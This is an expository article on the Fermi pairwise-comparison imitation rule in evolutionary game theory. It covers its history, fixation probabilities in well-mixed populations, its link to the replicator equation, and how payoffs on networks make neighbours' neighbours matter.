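# The Fermi pairwise-comparison rule on networks: from well-mixed populations to nodes with different neighbourhoods

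## Games, networks and the Fermi function

The Fermi pairwise-comparison rule, a formula from evolutionary game theory, gives the probability that one individual adopts another's strategy. This probability depends only on how much more or less the other has earned. Biologists, economists and physicists use the rule to model how cooperation and other behaviours spread through a population. In some of these models the population is well-mixed, meaning that every individual is equally likely to meet every other. Other models place the individuals on a network, where each one meets only its neighbours, so two individuals with the same strategy can earn quite different amounts.

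### Four games

In evolutionary game theory, each player has a strategy, and strategies that earn more tend to become more common. Players need not work out which strategy is best. The games below are symmetric, meaning that a player's payoff depends on the two choices and not on which player it is. Such a game with two strategies, cooperate and defect, has four possible payoffs, which describe it completely.

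| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| A defector earns | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The ranking of the four payoffs determines the type of game. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, distinguish three rankings in which mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection but may still not arise. The examples in the table use the payoffs 1 to 4 in different orders.

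| Game | Ranking | Example: R, S, T, P | Better choice for a player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 1, 4, 2 | Defect, whatever the partner does |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | 3, 2, 4, 1 | The opposite of the partner's choice |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 4, 1, 3, 2 | The same as the partner's choice |

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road takes an amount of labour c, which they share equally if both dig. So R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. If c is smaller than b, a driver whose partner stays in the car does better to dig alone than to stay put. If c lies between b and 2b, digging alone is a loss, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag gives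 the highest payoff if the partner does so too and the lowest if the partner goes after a hare.

The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector does nothing. Hence R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Defecting saves exactly c against either kind of partner, since T − R and P − S both equal c, which shortens many calculations. The prisoner's dilemma in the table is a donation game with 2 added to each payoff. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs R, S, T and P are 1, −1, 2 and 0, and adding 2 gives 3, 1, 4 and 2.

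### Revision on a network

Strategies spread because individuals revise them. In the usual scheme, every individual holds one strategy and plays it against all its partners. A randomly chosen individual, the focal node, then gets an opportunity to change its strategy. Under an imitation rule, the focal node looks at one other individual, the role model, and either adopts the role model's strategy or keeps its own, while the role model's strategy stays the same.

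This process does not require conscious thought. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review for physicists, that replacing one animal with another's offspring has the same mathematical form as imitation. Copying alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so a finite population that changes only by copying eventually becomes uniform, although the time this takes grows very quickly with population size.

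A network consists of nodes, here the players, and links between pairs of them. The neighbourhood of node i is the set of nodes linked to it, and the number of nodes in that set is its degree, k_i. On a square lattice, a grid like a chessboard, each node usually has four neighbours. Modellers join the opposite edges of the grid so that nodes at the border also have four. A network is regular if all its nodes have the same degree and heterogeneous if their degrees differ.

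Nodes can differ greatly in degree, the number of neighbours they have. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k falls off as k to the power −γ, where γ is typically between 2 and 3. At γ = 2.5, nodes with 100 links are about 316 times rarer than nodes with 10, but their share is far from negligible, and a few hubs have even more links. In most models, players use the same links for playing and copying, though Szabó and Fáth note that the two activities can run on separate networks.

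### From a payoff difference to a probability

Write π_i for the focal node's present payoff and π_j for the role model's. The payoff difference is Δ = π_j − π_i, which is positive when the role model has earned more. The Fermi function turns this number into a probability:

f(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The selection strength β ≥ 0 sets how strongly payoff differences affect the change. In Fermi imitation, the focal node copies the role model with probability f(Δ). If β = 1 and the role model has earned one unit more than the focal node, this probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.368 ≈ 0.731. The middle column below gives further values at β = 1, and the columns on either side give values for weaker and stronger selection.

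| Payoff difference Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.401 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| −1 | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Each column is symmetric about the middle row, because f(Δ) and f(−Δ) add up to 1. If a defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.731, that cooperator would copy the defector with probability 0.269. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) uses the function this way, giving each link between a cooperator and a defector two probabilities, one for each direction of change.

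The odds of copying, f/(1 − f), are exp(βΔ). At β = 1, each extra unit of payoff difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The odds never reach zero, so a worse-off role model always has some chance of being copied. At β = 10 and Δ = −1, this chance rounds to zero in the table, but it is about one in 22,000, and a long simulation with many nodes will produce such events.

At β = 0 the function equals 1/2 for every payoff difference Δ, so payoffs have no influence. Strategies still spread by chance, and one can take over the population. When β is slightly above zero, a regime theorists call weak selection, the function is close to the straight line 1/2 + βΔ/4. This approximation is accurate when βΔ is small. With β = 0.01 and Δ = 4 it gives 0.51, which agrees with the exact value to four decimal places. With β = 1 and Δ = 4 it gives 1.5, which is not a valid probability.

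As β grows very large, the curve turns into a step. The focal node then always copies a role model that has earned more, never copies one that has earned less, and copies with probability 1/2 if they have earned exactly the same. The revising node and its role model are still chosen at random.

Physicists usually write the function with the noise K = 1/β instead of β, so strong selection corresponds to low noise. For instance, *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026) applies the rule to heterogeneous networks of 1,000 nodes with K = 0.1, which is β = 10. The review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) writes the selection strength as w, and *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* writes it as s.

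These values of β are hard to interpret without the payoffs, because β and Δ enter the formula only as a product. Multiplying all payoffs by λ has the same effect as multiplying β by λ (*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, 2008). A selection strength of 1 is weak when payoffs differ by hundredths and very strong when they differ by hundreds.

Evolutionary game theory does not require the Fermi function. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) treats it as one member of a large family, in which the probability of copying can be any function of the payoff difference that does not fall as the difference grows. Szabó and Fáth list several alternatives, including a rule under which the focal node copies only better earners, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. With the Fermi function, a single parameter adjusts the rule smoothly from pure chance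 to strict selection, and mistakes are possible at every setting in between.

The name comes from statistical physics, where the function describes how electrons and similar particles fill energy levels. Levels well below a certain energy are almost always full, levels well above it are almost always empty, and the temperature sets how gradual the change is. In the evolutionary rule, the payoff difference replaces energy and K replaces temperature. The sign of the difference is reversed because particles tend to occupy low energy levels, while the rule favours high payoffs.

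The Fermi rule is more closely related to Glauber dynamics, which the physicist Roy Glauber introduced in 1963 for the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point either up or down. One magnet at a time may flip, with a probability that depends on the change in energy through the same S-shaped curve. A grid of cooperators and defectors closely resembles a grid of magnets, which is a large part of why physicists were drawn to the subject.

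### From the lattice to the well-mixed population

The earliest use of the Fermi rule that later papers commonly cite is in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), by the economist Lawrence Blume. Blume places the players on a lattice. In the version restated in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), each player earns the sum of its payoffs against its neighbours and revises its strategy at its own random times.

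Blume's 1993 choice rule makes the logarithm of the odds between two strategies proportional to the difference in their payoffs, as Blume explained in *How Noise Matters* (1994). This is another form of the Fermi function. However, Blume's players respond to what their neighbours are doing rather than copying anyone, and the payoff difference is what a player would gain by switching strategies.

Two Hungarian physicists, Szabó and Tőke (1998), introduced copying with the Fermi function in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. They placed cooperators and defectors on grids of between 200 and 1,000 sites a side and set R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, so b in their paper is the temptation to defect, not the benefit in a donation game. (Because P equals S, this is strictly a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma.) Each player adds up its payoffs from games with its four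 neighbours and from one game with itself. Szabó and Tőke took the game with itself from an earlier lattice model by Martin Nowak and Robert May. A randomly chosen player then copies the strategy of a randomly chosen neighbour with the probability that the Fermi function assigns to the difference between their total payoffs.

Suppose b = 1.2 and K = 0.1, and a single defector is surrounded by cooperators on the grid. The defector earns 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. Each cooperator next to it earns 4, with 3 from its cooperating neighbours and 1 from playing itself. The difference is 0.8, so βΔ = 8, and a neighbour that compares itself with the defector will almost certainly copy it.

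The two adjacent defectors now have only three cooperating neighbours each, so each earns 3.6, while the cooperators around them still earn 4. This difference of 0.4 favours cooperation. With βΔ = 4, a defector that compares itself with a cooperating neighbour copies it with probability 0.982. One of the pair soon becomes a cooperator, the remaining defector spreads again, and the result is a small group of defectors that moves around the grid. Above b = 4/3, 3b exceeds 4 and the pair is no longer vulnerable in this way.

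Raising the temptation b further reduces the share of cooperators. At K = 0.1 and b = 1.4, cooperators on the lattice make up about half the population and survive in compact colonies, where they mostly meet one another. They vanish at b of about 1.847, or about 1.664 with more noise (K = 0.5). In a well-mixed population under the same kind of copying, they would die out at any b above 1.

The threshold of 1.847 depends heavily on self-play, in which each player also plays the game with itself. Self-play adds 1 to every cooperator's total and nothing to a defector's, and at K = 0.1 one extra unit of payoff multiplies the odds of being copied by about 22,000. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki dropped self-play in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005), and the threshold fell almost to 1. It was highest at a noise of about K = 0.32 and fell towards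 1 as the noise became very small or very large. At K = 0.4, near that peak, Szabó and Fáth report a threshold of 1.073. Lattices can therefore protect cooperators under Fermi imitation, but on a plain square grid without self-play they do so only for a narrow range of temptations.

Students now usually learn the well-mixed theory first, although it was developed last. In 2006 Traulsen and colleagues took the Fermi function from earlier work, citing both Blume and Szabó and Tőke, and applied it to copying in a finite well-mixed population. They found a closed formula for the chance that cooperators take over. Parts of the well-mixed theory had appeared before. Blume had applied the response rule to an unstructured population by 1994, and Szabó and colleagues had written down the equation for copying in a very large well-mixed population as a baseline for their lattices.

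## The rule in a well-mixed population

Traulsen and colleagues consider a population of N individuals, j of them cooperators, in which everyone plays once with everyone else. (The letter j now stands for a number of cooperators, not for a role model.) Nobody plays against itself, so a cooperator has j − 1 cooperating partners and a defector has j. The total payoffs are

π_C = (j − 1)R + (N − j)S

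π_D = jT + (N − j − 1)P

Their example of a prisoner's dilemma has N = 20 and R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2. With ten cooperators, each cooperator earns 9 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 37 and each defector earns 10 × 4 + 9 × 2 = 58, a difference of −21. All cooperators earn the same, and so do all defectors, so the difference is the same whichever cooperator and defector are compared.

### One more cooperator or one fewer

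The number of cooperators can change only when the focal individual and the role model have different strategies, and then it changes by at most one. It rises if the focal individual is a defector, the role model is a cooperator and the defector copies. A random draw gives a defector with probability (N − j)/N and a cooperator with probability j/N, so the probability of one more cooperator is

p⁺(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_C − π_D)))

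The probability of one fewer has the same first two factors, but now a cooperator copies a defector, which reverses the sign of the payoff difference:

p⁻(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(β(π_C − π_D)))

In the example with ten cooperators and β = 0.01, the number of cooperators rises with probability 0.112, falls with probability 0.138 and stays the same with probability 0.75. In a uniform population both p⁺ and p⁻ are zero, so the process stops.

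Models differ in small details of the draw. If the role model always comes from the other N − 1 individuals, both probabilities grow by the factor N/(N − 1). In the original 2006 procedure, one member of a mixed pair always takes over the other's strategy, which doubles both probabilities, as *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* points out. These variants run at different speeds, but they share the ratio

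p⁻(j)/p⁺(j) = exp(−β(π_C − π_D))

This ratio determines which strategy is likely to win. With a difference of −21 and β = 0.01, the ratio is exp(0.21), or about 1.234, so losing one cooperator is about 23% more likely than gaining one.

### The chance of taking over

Let φ_k be the fixation probability of k cooperators, the chance that they eventually take over the whole population. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* derives it by looking one step ahead. From j cooperators the population moves to j + 1, moves to j − 1 or stays where it is, so

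φ_j = p⁺(j) φ_{j+1} + p⁻(j) φ_{j−1} + (1 − p⁺(j) − p⁻(j)) φ_j

Writing γ_j for the ratio p⁻(j)/p⁺(j) and rearranging gives

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = γ_j (φ_j − φ_{j−1})

Each additional cooperator therefore raises the chance of a takeover by γ_j times as much as the previous one did. All N increases add up to 1, because φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. It follows that

φ_k = (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{k−1}) / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1})

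This holds for any process that moves one step at a time. The Fermi function simplifies it because every γ_j is an exponential, so multiplying them only requires adding payoff differences. If β = 0, every γ_j is 1 and φ_k = k/N.

Collecting the terms that contain j shows how the payoff difference depends on the number of cooperators:

π_C − π_D = (R − S − T + P)j + N(S − P) − R + P

In the prisoner's dilemma above, R − S − T + P is zero and the rest is −21, so the difference is −21 for every mixture of cooperators and defectors. Such a game is said to have equal gains from switching, meaning that switching strategy changes a player's payoff by the same amount whether the partner cooperates or defects. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) calls these games additive and includes the donation game among them, but not the stag hunt.

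With equal gains, γ is the same at every step and the sums are geometric series:

φ_k = (γ^k − 1)/(γ^N − 1), where γ = exp(21β) in the example

Starting from ten cooperators with β = 0.01, the probability that cooperators take over is (8.166 − 1)/(66.69 − 1) ≈ 0.109, compared with 0.5 without selection. The table gives this probability for other starting numbers of cooperators.

| Cooperators at the start (of 20) | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
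|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.212 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.109 | 0.000 |
| 15 | 0.750 | 0.709 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
| 19 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.808 | 0.122 |

At β = 0.01, a single comparison is close to a coin toss. A defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.448, and a cooperator copies a defector with probability 0.552. But a takeover needs many comparisons, so the small bias builds up. One defector among 19 cooperators takes over with probability 0.192, 54 times the chance of one cooperator taking over among 19 defectors.

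In the other two games, the payoff difference changes with j. With the stag hunt payoffs R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, the difference is 2j − 22, so cooperators earn less than defectors when j is below 11 and more when j is above 11. At β = 0.1, the probability that cooperators take over is 0.003 starting from five cooperators, 0.5 from 11 and 0.988 from 16. Stronger selection makes this rise steeper.

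The snowdrift payoffs R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1 give a difference of 18 − 2j. Selection pushes the population towards nine cooperators from both sides, but chance eventually leaves only cooperators or only defectors. Defectors usually take over because nine is closer to 0 than to 20. Traulsen and colleagues found that cooperators take over with a probability of about 15% at β = 0.05 and about 2% at β = 0.1, almost regardless of whether they start as a quarter or three quarters of the population. Fixation can take extremely long because the average time to reach it in such games grows exponentially with both N and β.

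### How weak is weak selection?

For small enough β, the fixation probability is k/N plus a correction proportional to β. In the prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, this approximation is

φ_k ≈ (k/N) × (1 − 21β(N − k)/2)

At β = 0.001 and k = 10, the linear approximation to the probability gives 0.4475, very close to the exact 0.4477. At β = 0.01 it gives −0.025, which is not a valid probability. The linear approximation to the Fermi function itself still works well at β = 0.01, where βΔ is only −0.21, but the effect on the whole population is already too large for a linear correction.

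*Universality of weak selection* therefore requires Nβ, not just β, to be much smaller than 1 when payoffs are averaged over a player's N − 1 opponents. Averaging divides every payoff in the example by 19, so β must be 19 times as large to give the same process. A β of 0.01 for total payoffs becomes 0.19 for averages, and Nβ is 3.8.

When selection is this weak, the exact shape of the copying function hardly matters. Under the one-third rule, which applies to games like the stag hunt, a single cooperator in a large population is more likely to take over than under neutrality if cooperators break even at a share below one third. The rule holds for every copying function that is positive and has a positive slope at Δ = 0. It fails in general for functions such as 1/(1 + exp(−Δ³)), whose slope there is zero. In the stag hunt above, cooperators break even at about one half, so a lone cooperator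 is less likely to take over than under neutrality.

### Large populations and the replicator equation

For large N it is more convenient to follow the share of cooperators, x = j/N. If one unit of time contains N opportunities to revise, each of which can change x by 1/N, the average rate of change is p⁺ − p⁻. The difference between f(Δ) and f(−Δ) is tanh(βΔ/2), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Without chance fluctuations, the share of cooperators therefore follows

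dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2)

For a finite population, Traulsen and colleagues add random noise of strength √(x(1 − x)/N). The noise does not depend on payoffs, because f(Δ) and f(−Δ) always add up to 1. A population 100 times as large has noise one tenth as strong.

The replicator equation is the standard description of selection in very large populations. With two strategies it is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

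When β(π_C − π_D) is small, tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2) is close to β(π_C − π_D)/2, so the share of cooperators grows in proportion to their payoff advantage. The Fermi equation then becomes the replicator equation with its rate of change multiplied by β/2.

The two equations diverge as selection gets stronger. Suppose payoffs are averages per opponent and defectors earn 1 more than cooperators. At β = 0.1, 1 and 10, the tanh factor is −0.050, −0.462 and −1.000, while the linear factor β(π_C − π_D)/2 is −0.05, −0.5 and −5. The tanh factor stays between −1 and 1 because players cannot change strategy more often than they get an opportunity to revise it.

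Both equations nevertheless have the same rest points and give the same direction of change. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) treats the tanh equation as a form of the replicator equation, whereas *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) states that the Fermi process does not reproduce the replicator equation. For two strategies in one population, this disagreement concerns only the speed of change.

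A linear copying rule leads to the replicator equation without requiring weak selection. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, used the copying probability 1/2 + (w/2)Δ/Δ_max, where w is between 0 and 1 and Δ_max is the largest payoff difference the game allows. In a single population with two strategies, the equations for this rule and for the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, differ only in speed. Traulsen et al. also found that a change of speed can alter the outcome in a game between two populations. There, the linear rule led in the limit to endless cycles around a mixed equilibrium, while the Moran process led into the equilibrium.

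Differences in total payoff can also grow with N. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the difference is −(N + 1). At β = 0.01, βΔ is −0.21 with 20 players and about −10 with 1,000. In the larger population, a defector copies a cooperator in only about one comparison in 22,000. Modellers therefore either average payoffs over opponents or reduce β as the population grows. In a well-mixed population, averaging is equivalent to dividing β by N − 1, since that is the number of opponents everyone has.

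Selection can be weak in every comparison and still make the outcome nearly certain. With averaged payoffs, β = 0.01 and a population of 10,000, the replicator equation describes the population well because βΔ is only about −0.01. But Nβ is 100, and 5,000 cooperators would take over with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²².

### Why one payoff difference is enough

A defector that looks at a cooperator sees what somebody else earns, not what it would earn itself by cooperating. In this population, however, the two are almost the same. The defector has j cooperating partners and N − j − 1 defecting ones. If it switched while everyone else kept their strategies, its payoff would change by

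g = j(R − T) + (N − j − 1)(S − P)

Subtracting g from π_C − π_D leaves only S − R, so

π_C − π_D = g + (S − R)

The constant arises because players do not play against themselves. The defector and its role model share N − 2 partners, and after switching, the defector would earn the same against them as the role model earns now. Their payoffs would differ only in the game they play with each other, where the defector would now meet a cooperator and earn R, while the role model currently meets a defector and earns S.

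In the example, g is −19 and S − R is −2, which add up to −21. In the equivalent donation game, with b = 2 and c = 1, the defector would incur a cost of 1 for each of its 19 partners if it cooperated. The remaining −2 arises because the defector receives a benefit of 2 from its cooperating role model, which cannot donate to itself.

For a cooperator that considers defecting, the same calculation gives π_D − π_C as its own gain from switching plus T − P. In the example, this is 19 + 2 = 21. In all three games R is larger than S and T is larger than P, so comparing payoffs is slightly worse for cooperation than calculating one's own gain. At β = 0.01, a defector in the example copies a cooperator with probability 0.448, but would switch with probability 0.453 if it applied the Fermi function to its own gain. In the snowdrift game with 20 players, a defector's own gain is zero at 9.5 cooperators,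 while the payoff difference is zero at 9.

Per interaction, the constant is (S − R)/(N − 1). In the prisoner's dilemma it shrinks from −0.105 with 20 players to −0.002 with 1,000, while the gain stays at −1. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2015) distinguishes "simple" evaluation, in which players look at the current payoff of each strategy, from "clever" evaluation, in which they allow for the effect of their own switch. Its results for large populations are the same in both cases.

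The constant can still decide the sign when the gain is close to zero. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, gives an example with a common strategy X and a rare strategy A. Both earn 2 against X, but against A, X earns 0 and A earns −1. A single A player earns 2 in every game, while each X player earns 0 instead of 2 in its game with A, so the A player's total payoff is 2 higher, however large the population. Yet an X player that switched to A would lose 1. Neill leaves out chance. With averaged payoffs, A's advantage is only 2/(N − 1), so at moderate β random drift would largely hide it.

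The argument also relies on games between pairs with fixed payoffs. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies a public goods game, in which cooperators contribute to a pool that is multiplied by r and shared equally among all N players. Suppose that N = 8, r = 12 and each cooperator contributes 1. A defector that started contributing would get back 12/8 = 1.5 from its contribution and gain 0.5. But everyone receives the same share, so a cooperator always earns 1 less than a defector, and Fermi imitation favours defection.

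The gap between the gain of 0.5 and the difference of −1 is the 1.5 that returns to the contributor. This gap does not shrink in larger populations if r stays above N. Foster and colleagues proved that under copying rules of this kind, with random mutations that favour neither strategy, cooperators cannot make up more than half the population in the long run.

The near-equality of payoff difference and gain and the simple formulas above depend on several assumptions. Szabó and Fáth list most of them among the simplifications that define a population game.

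- **The same opponents.** Apart from each other, the focal individual and the role model face exactly the same players. This is why one player's payoff is informative about what the other could earn.
- **The same number of interactions.** Everyone plays N − 1 games. Adding 2 to every payoff therefore raises all totals by 2(N − 1) and leaves the differences unchanged.
- **The same payoffs for the same choices.** If players differ in their costs or benefits, a strategy that works for the role model may be a poor choice for the focal individual.
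- **A full round of games before each comparison.** If everyone plays only one randomly chosen opponent, two cooperators can earn different amounts. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows that a linear copying rule still leads to the replicator equation in this case, but a nonlinear rule such as Fermi's does not. With the prisoner's dilemma above, equal shares of both strategies in a large population and β = 1, a defector copies a cooperator with an average probability of 0.329 after single games, compared with 0.269 if both earn their average payoffs.
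- **A state described by one number.** Since all cooperators are interchangeable, j determines every payoff and every probability. A population of 20 has 21 such states, but if it matters which individuals cooperate, as it generally does on a network, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million.

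## Working out each node's payoff before the comparison

On a network, each node has its own set of opponents, so a modeller has to work out payoffs node by node before applying the Fermi function. (From here on, j is again the role model and no longer a number of cooperators.) The usual choice is the accumulated payoff, which is the sum of what a node earns on all its links. Suppose that n_i of node i's k_i neighbours cooperate. Then

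π_i = n_i R + (k_i − n_i) S if i cooperates

π_i = n_i T + (k_i − n_i) P if i defects

Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, put this sum into the Fermi function in simulations of 4,000 nodes with eight neighbours on average. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) still uses accumulated payoffs, for 900 agents with K = 0.1, and notes that the size of the payoffs varies with the number of partners. Some models divide the sum by the node's degree instead.

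In the donation game, a cooperator at node i earns b n_i − c k_i and a defector earns b n_i. In a well-mixed population, every node has degree N − 1, so these payoffs equal the totals in the previous section.

### A defector with two neighbours, a cooperator with five

For example, in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the focal node i is a defector with two neighbours, the cooperator j and another defector. It receives 3 from j and nothing from the defector, so π_i = 3. Node j has five neighbours, i and four cooperators. It receives 4 × 3 = 12 from the cooperators and gives up 5 × 1 = 5 by donating to all five neighbours, so π_j = 7.

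The payoff difference is 7 − 3 = 4. If node i picks j for the comparison, it copies j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.982 at β = 1. If i picks its other neighbour, which is also a defector, i remains a defector whether or not it copies.

On the link between them, i earns 3 and j loses 1, so the defector is 4 ahead. But j earns 8 from its four other links, 2 from each, while i earns nothing from its other link. In a donation game, a defector always earns b + c more than a cooperator on the link between them, so a cooperator can only have the higher total payoff through its other links.

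For any defector i and neighbouring cooperator j, the difference is

π_j − π_i = b(n_j − n_i) − c k_j

In a well-mixed population, n_j is always one less than n_i, so the difference is −b − c(N − 1), which is negative regardless of the share of cooperators. On a network, n_j can exceed n_i by as much as k_j − 2, since j has at least one defecting neighbour (i) and i has at least one cooperating neighbour (j). With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with three neighbours can at most earn the same as a defector next to it, and it needs at least four to earn more.

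Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos made this comparison for hubs in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (2009). In their game, two players can each pay 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by F and split equally. At F = 1.5, a contributor gives its partner 0.75 and loses 0.25, so this is the game above with all payoffs divided by four. They found that a cooperating hub's advantage over a defecting neighbour depends crucially on how many more cooperating neighbours the hub has than the defector. A defector with few links is easier to beat than a defecting hub because it can exploit only a few cooperators.

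### The influence of second neighbours

If j's four other neighbours turn into defectors one at a time, node i still earns 3, because none of them is linked to i and i's own two neighbours keep the same strategies.

| Cooperators among j's other four neighbours | π_j | π_j − π_i | Copying probability, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.599 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
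| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.450 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| 1 | −2 | −5 | 0.378 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Each additional defector among j's neighbours lowers j's payoff by 3, which at β = 1 divides the odds that i copies j by about 20. At β = 10 (the common setting K = 0.1), almost all of the change in the probability of copying happens when the number of cooperating neighbours falls from three to two. That probability drops from nearly 1 to about two in a billion.

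The probability that node i copies a neighbour j depends on j's payoff, which depends on the strategies of j's neighbours. It therefore depends on nodes two steps away from i, which i never plays against. *Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Epperlein, Siegmund and Stehlík, 2014) defines a quantity as having dependency radius r if its value at a node can depend only on the strategies of nodes at most r steps away. A node's payoff has radius 1, while the imitation process has radius 2. The paper uses a deterministic rule in which each node takes the strategy with the highest payoff among itself and its neighbours, but Fermi imitation has the same radius because it also uses neighbours' payoffs.

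On a square lattice where each node has four neighbours, eight nodes are two steps away. On a heterogeneous network, the number of nodes two steps away can be far larger relative to the number of neighbours. If a node has two neighbours and one of them is a hub with 100 links, the outcome of a comparison between the node and the hub depends on their own two strategies, that of the node's other neighbour, and those of up to 99 other nodes linked to the hub.

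When games involve more than two players, a node's payoff can depend on more distant nodes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, include a public goods game in which each node organises one group game with all its neighbours and also joins the games its neighbours organise. A node then shares a group with its neighbours' neighbours, so its payoff depends on nodes two steps away. Its role model's payoff can depend on nodes three steps away from the first node.

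The second step also determines whether differences in degree matter. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos, 2025) studies populations in which nodes often change strategy for reasons unrelated to the game. Under Fermi imitation with weak selection, the average degree of the nodes and the average degree of their neighbours both affect whether cooperation is favoured. Under rules that respond only to the strategies of a node's neighbours, inequality in degree makes no difference. Mittal and colleagues attribute the contrast to the payoff comparison, because a neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's own neighbours.

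### Cooperation no longer has one payoff

With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with five neighbours earns between −5 and 10, in steps of 3, depending on how many of them cooperate. A cooperator whose only neighbour is a defector earns −1.

Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, point out that individuals with the same strategy differ in payoff even on a random network where everyone has the same number of links. In one of their settings, each node has four neighbours and plays a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = −0.01, T = 1.01 and P = 0. A cooperator there earns 4, 2.99, 1.98, 0.97 or −0.04, depending on whether four, three, two, one or none of its neighbours cooperate.

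Putting the average payoff of all cooperators into the Fermi function would give wrong probabilities. Suppose two copies of the defector i each earn 3. The first compares itself with a cooperator that earns 7, and the second with a cooperator that earns −5. The cooperators earn 1 on average, 2 less than the defectors, so at β = 1 the Fermi function gives a copying probability of 0.119. The actual probabilities are 0.982 for the first defector, which is almost certain to switch, and 0.0003 for the second, with an average of 0.491.

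The number of cooperators alone also no longer determines p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities of gaining or losing a cooperator. If two of j's cooperating neighbours became defectors and two defectors far away became cooperators, the total would stay the same, but i's probability of copying j would drop from 0.982 to 0.119. Pinheiro and colleagues therefore calculated the direction of change numerically, averaging over all nodes and many simulated histories.

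The more neighbours a focal node and its role model share, the more the role model's payoff reflects the focal node's own surroundings. In a well-mixed population they share everyone else. On a square lattice with four neighbours per node they share nobody, because the lattice has no triangles. If diagonal neighbours count as well, each node has eight neighbours. A node and its role model then share four of their seven other neighbours if they are side by side, and two if they touch diagonally. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, compared lattices with random networks of the same degree under a different rule, in which nodes copy only better earners. With four neighbours per node the results were very similar. With six or eight, where linked nodes on the lattices share neighbours, cooperation did markedly better on the lattices in stag hunts and somewhat worse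 in snowdrift games.

### What the focal node needs to know

Wang and colleagues classify copying rules by the information they require. Under pairwise comparison, a node uses its own strategy and payoff and those of one neighbour, and gives the two payoffs equal weight. The equal weighting is easier to see if the Fermi function is written as

f = exp(βπ_j) / (exp(βπ_i) + exp(βπ_j))

In the example, this is exp(7)/(exp(3) + exp(7)), again 0.982. Other rules require more information about the neighbourhood and less about the node itself. Under the death-birth rule, for instance, a node ignores its own payoff and chooses among all its neighbours, and is more likely to copy those with higher payoffs.

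Fermi imitation uses j's payoff but no other information about j's neighbourhood. If j is a cooperator, it earns 7 when four of its five neighbours cooperate, but also when five of eight or six of eleven do, and i copies it with the same probability in all three cases. The rule therefore does not distinguish between a node that does well because most of its neighbours cooperate and one that does well because it has many neighbours.

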